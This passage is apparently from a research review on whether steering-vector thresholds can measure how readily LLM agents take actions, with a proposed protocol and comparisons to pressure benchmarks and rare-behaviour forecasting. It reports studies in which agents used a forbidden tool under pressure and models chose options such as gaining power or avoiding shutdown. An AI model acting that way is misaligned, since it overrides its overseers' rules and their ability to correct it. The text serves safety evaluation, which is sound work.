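Comparisons within a row are safer, but the contrast can still favour one model. Gemma became less agreeable when Kelkar and colleagues steered towards the Scientist and Contrarian roles, whereas Qwen became less agreeable when they steered away from them. Even with vectors built in the same way, the threshold for the same change in behaviour would be positive for Gemma and negative for Qwen.

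### A minimum protocol

These failures suggest what a comparison of thresholds would need at least:

1. Give every model the same tasks, tools, role instructions, number of turns and sampling settings. The models' formats for tool calls will differ, and the format template strongly affects how often a model calls a tool, so repeat the sweep with a second template.

2. Build the vectors from the same contrast and the same number of examples. In Braun's tests, 150 pairs were enough for most datasets to come within a cosine similarity of 0.95 of the vector from 500 pairs. Use at least three vectors per model, from differently worded prompts. Seven styles of prompt gave Braun vectors for the same behaviour with similarities as low as 0.07, although they steered about equally well on average.

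3. Test at least three layers, chosen by the same rule in each model, and report all of them. If one model gets a longer search for its most responsive layer, its threshold will tend to come out lower for that reason alone.

4. Start with about seven widely spaced doses, including zero and some negative ones, then add about six close to the crossing. Continue far enough above the crossing to show whether the curve turns back.

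5. Report coherence and well-formed calls at every dose, and keep the failed runs in the count. In Pinto's unusable OLMo-2-7B sweep, none of the 200 chat runs at the top dose was coherent, so that dose vanished from the chat curve. Two agent runs survived and kept it in the agent curve. The code could not compute their uncertainty and assigned the smallest value allowed, which gave the worst point in the sweep the greatest weight.

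6. Run about ten random vectors of equal length at a low dose, near the threshold and at the top of the grid, and report their mean and standard deviation.

7. State the baseline, the sensitivity and the threshold together, each with its uncertainty. Give the threshold as a coefficient, as a share of the stream's length and in standard deviations of the model's own projections.

With 200 runs at each of 13 doses, one curve takes 2,600 runs. Testing three vectors at three layers would take 23,400 runs per model, and testing the random vectors at one layer would add another 6,000. Testing all three vectors at one layer, and only one of them at the other two layers, needs just five curves, or 13,000 runs. For calls at the first token, measuring the log-probability can replace most of these runs, and full runs are needed only to check coherence.

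If two models keep the same order across all units, vectors and layers, the choice of unit is unlikely to have produced that order. If the order changes with any of these, the sweep has not ranked the models, even if the confidence interval around each threshold is narrow.

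## Does the threshold predict what an unsteered agent does?

Even if two models rank the same way in every unit of dose, that ranking may not match how often they act without steering. A threshold is worth measuring only if it predicts something about the unsteered agent, such as how often it acts or how easily a new situation would make it act.

### The case for and the case against

The best argument for measuring thresholds is that action rates are little help in comparing agents that nearly always act, or agents that nearly never do. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports how often 14 agents acted on a request instead of asking the user a question. Nine of them acted in 89% to 100% of cases, which leaves little room to rank them by rate.

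Models that seem equally safe when each request is tried once can differ in how often they produce rare harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. With fewer than about 1,000 samples per request, Llama had seemed safer than Qwen. A sweep of steering strengths might reveal such differences in a few hundred runs.

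Steering is also an intervention, so a vector that starts the action has changed something the action depends on, which even an accurate probe does not do. The threshold may therefore show how small a change would cause the action in an agent that never took it during testing.

The main argument against the threshold is that it combines a model's baseline with its sensitivity to steering, which varies even within one model. On the paired prompts, Gong and colleagues' vector moved the logit of Qwen3-8B's tool-call marker by about 7.4 in either direction. In customer-service conversations, the same vector at the same coefficient raised the logit by 19.4 where the model would have replied in text, but lowered it by only 5.6 where the model would have called a tool. If the log-odds changed in proportion to these shifts, two situations equally far from the decision boundary could have thresholds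 that differ in size by more than a factor of three.

Sensitivity also depends on how the model represents the action. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how accessible a concept is to a linear readout. In five models, this score correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. A low threshold may therefore mean only that a vector can easily reach the concept. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, a non-linear readout of the final reasoning tokens predicted how decided an agent was, with a correlation of 0.77. But a vector added at the same place worked no better than a random one. A sweep there would probably give no threshold, even for an agent that acts readily.

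Steering may also put the model into states that no prompt produces. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that the log-odds stop changing linearly with steering strength in such states. This problem is greatest for agents that never act in ordinary tests, because they need the strongest steering to act. A threshold would be most useful for these same agents.

### Agreement with unsteered rates

The most direct test is to measure thresholds and unsteered rates for many models and tasks, and check whether lower thresholds go with higher rates. No published study appears to have done this. Chen and colleagues report steered and unsteered call rates for five models, but do not test whether thresholds predict the unsteered rates. The sign of a threshold already depends on whether the unsteered rate is above 50%, so a fair test would use only agents on one side of 50%, perhaps those with rates of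 1% to 30%, which act often enough for their actions to be counted.

One result from Chen and colleagues is evidence against a simple match between the threshold and unsteered behavior. The searches that steering added in Qwen3-4B were mostly about obscure subjects. But without steering, the average log-probability of a search call was nearly the same for obscure and famous subjects, so it does not explain on which questions the model started searching first.

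The vector may have a stronger effect when the model doesn't know the answer. In that case, the differences in threshold between questions come from sensitivity rather than from the baseline. Alternatively, some calls may have begun later in the response, where the first-token score misses them. Measuring the slope for each question would help decide between these explanations.

### What a threshold adds to the log-probability

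Predictions that use both the threshold and the log-probability of acting should also be more accurate than predictions that use the log-probability alone. No published work seems to have tested this either.

For a call at the first token, the log-probability already gives the rate at which an unsteered agent makes the call, so the threshold cannot improve on it in the same situation. The threshold adds information only where sensitivity to the steering vector differs, and that information is useful only if this sensitivity predicts sensitivity to changes in ordinary use, such as a reworded request or an approaching deadline.

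A researcher could test this by measuring the log-probability and the threshold in one setting, then counting unsteered actions in another, such as the tenth turn of a longer task. The researcher would then fit two models to predict these counts, one using the log-probability alone and one using both measures. If the second model predicts no better than the first for agents left out of the fit, the sweep was not worth running.

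### Stability across vectors, layers and prompts

Researchers have tested some aspects of stability, mostly on behaviours other than tool calls. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reports how often Llama-3.1-8B refused requests under six steering vectors, each made from a different selection of data. The refusal rate ranged from 35% to 59% at a coefficient of 4 and from 70% to 99% at 6. By linear interpolation, the six vectors reach a 50% refusal rate at coefficients between 3.5 and 4.9.

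Each rate comes from 100 prompts, which gives each crossing a standard error of roughly 0.3. With that error, the crossings for six equally effective vectors would typically spread over about 0.7, half the observed spread. The choice of data can therefore change a threshold by a substantial fraction, so a similar difference between two models would not show that one acts more readily.

A vector's effect also depends on how it is made. Bigelow and colleagues found that vectors computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than vectors computed from single questions, even when both were scaled to the same length. They also found that steering usually worked in only one or a few layers.

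The most careful evidence on changes of prompt is Pinto's comparison of chat and agent scaffolds, in which most midpoints shifted. Pinto repeated the analysis with 56 combinations of methods, and for every accepted comparison the direction of the shift was the same in at least 93% of them. The size of the shift was less certain and varied up to threefold with the type of curve fitted.

Some of this instability may reflect real changes in the agent's behaviour. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a rare action, a thousandfold change in probability moves the log-odds by about 6.9, so with a sensitivity of 2 the threshold should move by about 3.5. A good measure should give the same result across vectors and layers, but change when a different prompt changes the agent's behaviour.

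### Prediction in new settings

A steering threshold would be most useful if it predicted what an agent does in settings where it has not been tested. No published study appears to have used a threshold from one setting to predict an agent's unsteered actions in another. Pinto preregistered a method for a related prediction, how far the midpoint would move between chat and agent settings, but the method failed on data outside the sample used to develop it.

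Bigelow and colleagues had more success with personas. They predicted how many examples in the prompt would make a model switch to a persona at steering strengths left out of the fit, and their predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results. But the fit and the test used the same questions and personas, so this tests prediction across steering strengths rather than across situations.

### Thresholds for one particular action

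A vector that makes all tool calls more likely is a poor measure of how readily an agent takes one particular irreversible or unauthorised action. At a coefficient of −2, Chen and colleagues' general vector lowered the log-probability of a call by 22.4 nats when e-mail was the only tool, and by 20.1 to 26.8 nats for the other five held-out tools. Gong and colleagues made their vector from coding prompts. After they adjusted its length, it started and stopped every call in 100 pairs each for web search, database queries and e-mail. Neither study tested an e-mail that nobody had asked for.

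The rate of an unauthorised action is the product of two quantities:

rate of the action = rate of any tool call × share of calls that are the action

Chen and colleagues' vector makes the model call tools more often but mostly doesn't change which tool it chooses. With Qwen3-4B at a coefficient of 2, all calls on trivia questions went to search, and 99% of those on arithmetic went to the calculator. Suppose an agent would choose the unauthorised action in 2% of its calls. If steering doesn't change that share, the curve levels off at 2% and the agent has no threshold. An agent that would choose the action in 0.02% of its calls has no threshold either, although the first agent is a hundred times as likely to choose it.

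Researchers therefore need a vector that contrasts the unauthorised action with a permitted way of doing the same job, and they need to check that it does not just increase every kind of action. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which steering Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour left a second behaviour at 0% at every layer and coefficient tested. After a particular kind of fine-tuning, steering towards the first behaviour did produce the second. A vector that is specific in one version of a model may not be specific in another, so researchers have to repeat the check for every model they compare.

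### Graded pressure in the prompt

Researchers can also push an agent towards an action with text. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a task and two simulated tools for completing it. The instructions forbade one tool and described the harm it would cause. The permitted tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as an approaching deadline or mounting financial losses, and had up to 12 turns at each level of pressure. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure.

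The table gives results for 8 of the 12 models. The last column is the average pressure level at which the agent first used the forbidden tool, counting only the scenarios in which it did so.

| Model | Used it without pressure | Used it by the highest level | Average level at first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 |
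| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 1.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool about equally often without pressure, but Gemini used it more than six times as often as Claude once pressure rose. Raising pressure in steps can therefore reveal differences that the rate without pressure does not show. Across all 12 models, the rates with and without pressure have a rank correlation of about 0.64, but with so few models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Some of the correlation is also automatic, because the rate with pressure counts all failures up to the highest level, including those that occurred before any pressure. A similar comparison between steering thresholds and unsteered rates would need several dozen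 models, or many tasks for each model.

Sehwag and colleagues call the last column "resilience". It is the closest equivalent to a steering threshold, but it leaves out the scenarios in which the agent never used the forbidden tool. GPT-4o therefore looks more resilient than o3, although it used the tool more than four times as often. If the threshold were instead the pressure level by which an agent had used the tool in half the scenarios, o3 and GPT-4o would have no threshold, and Qwen 3 8B would have passed its threshold before any pressure.

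The pressure levels are also ordered but not evenly spaced. Earlier messages stay in the conversation, so an agent at level 8 has already been through seven other levels, whereas each dose in a steering sweep can start from a fresh run. When the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, OpenAI o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although its instructions still described the harm.

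An advantage of this method is that it only produces states that a prompt can produce. It could also provide the missing test of prediction, because four of the 12 models have open weights. A researcher could measure the steering threshold in each scenario without pressure, then check whether it predicts the level of pressure at which the agent gives way.

### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a small sample of prompts to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set. For each sampled prompt, they measured the probability p that an answer shows the behaviour. They took the ten highest probabilities and converted each to a score, −log(−log p). They fitted a straight line between this score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and extended the line to rarer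 prompts.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. From the first probability to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. The line implies that it falls by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer, so one prompt in 100,000 would have a probability of at least 13%.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given different system prompts, would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. When no prompt in the small sample made the misaligned option more likely than not, their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. These tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that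 a model may behave differently in open-ended situations.

This method suits a developer who wants to know whether any of a million users will see the behaviour, but it doesn't measure how close an agent is to acting in one particular situation.

### Recovering the unsteered rate from steered runs

Angell and colleagues also use steering, but they convert the results back into an unsteered probability. They sample answers from a steered model and weight each one by how much steering changed its probability:

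unsteered rate ≈ average of (1 if the behaviour occurs, otherwise 0) × (probability of the answer without steering / probability with steering)

Suppose a steered model shows the behaviour in half its answers, and steering made each of those answers 5,000 times as likely. The unsteered rate is then 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In practice, this factor differs between answers, and the more it varies, the more samples the estimate needs. To limit the variation, the researchers can steer only the first few tokens and let the unsteered model finish, or mix the steered and unsteered probabilities at every token. They choose these settings and the steering strength automatically.

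For most of the harmful requests, 1,000 steered samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 unsteered ones. The method can estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Unlike a threshold, the estimate does not depend on the log-odds following a straight line, and it has the same unit in every model. A poor steering vector makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it on average. However, a small sample can miss the important answers and give an estimate that is far too low.

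Angell and colleagues tested text answers, not agents' actions. The same formula could apply to an agent, because outside software responds the same way to the same call whether or not the researcher steers the model. Only the probabilities of the model's own tokens would enter the weight. Over twenty turns, however, the weight would be a product of thousands of ratios and could vary enormously, so the researcher would probably have to steer only a short stretch. If this worked, it would provide the unsteered rates needed to check thresholds for rare actions, but researchers would then have much less reason to use thresholds as a substitute for those rates.

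### Steering measured in examples

Bigelow and colleagues' formula puts steering and examples in the prompt on the same scale. With N examples of the behaviour,

log-odds = b + s × coefficient + g × N^(1 − α)

The constants g and α describe how strongly examples affect the model and how quickly their effect diminishes. Setting the steering term equal to the example term gives the number of examples that would have the same effect as a given coefficient:

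equivalent examples = (s × coefficient / g)^(1 / (1 − α))

If two agents have thresholds of 3 and 6 and a sensitivity of 2, with g = 1 and α = 0.5, their thresholds correspond to 36 and 144 examples, so doubling the threshold here quadruples the number of examples.

This conversion partly answers the concern about unnatural states. A long prompt could produce a push worth 36 examples, but not one worth ten million. But models differ in how strongly they respond to examples, so the converted threshold still reflects that sensitivity as well as the baseline. The evidence comes from simple questions with at most 128 examples in the prompt, so the formula would need testing on an agent's own history of actions.

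### Access to the model's activations

A steering sweep requires access to the model's activations, so outside researchers can run one only on models whose weights they can download. A developer could also run one on its own closed models. Most published sweeps of tool calls use open-weight models with roughly 4 to 35 billion parameters, and their results may not hold for much larger models.

Graded pressure requires only the ability to send prompts and read the replies. So does repeated sampling, which Jones and colleagues used for some of their forecasts, although it takes more compute. Recovering an unsteered rate by reweighting requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs. Angell and colleagues built their unsafe version of the model by steering, but they note that prompting or fine-tuning could also produce one, so a researcher could try the method without access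 to the activations.
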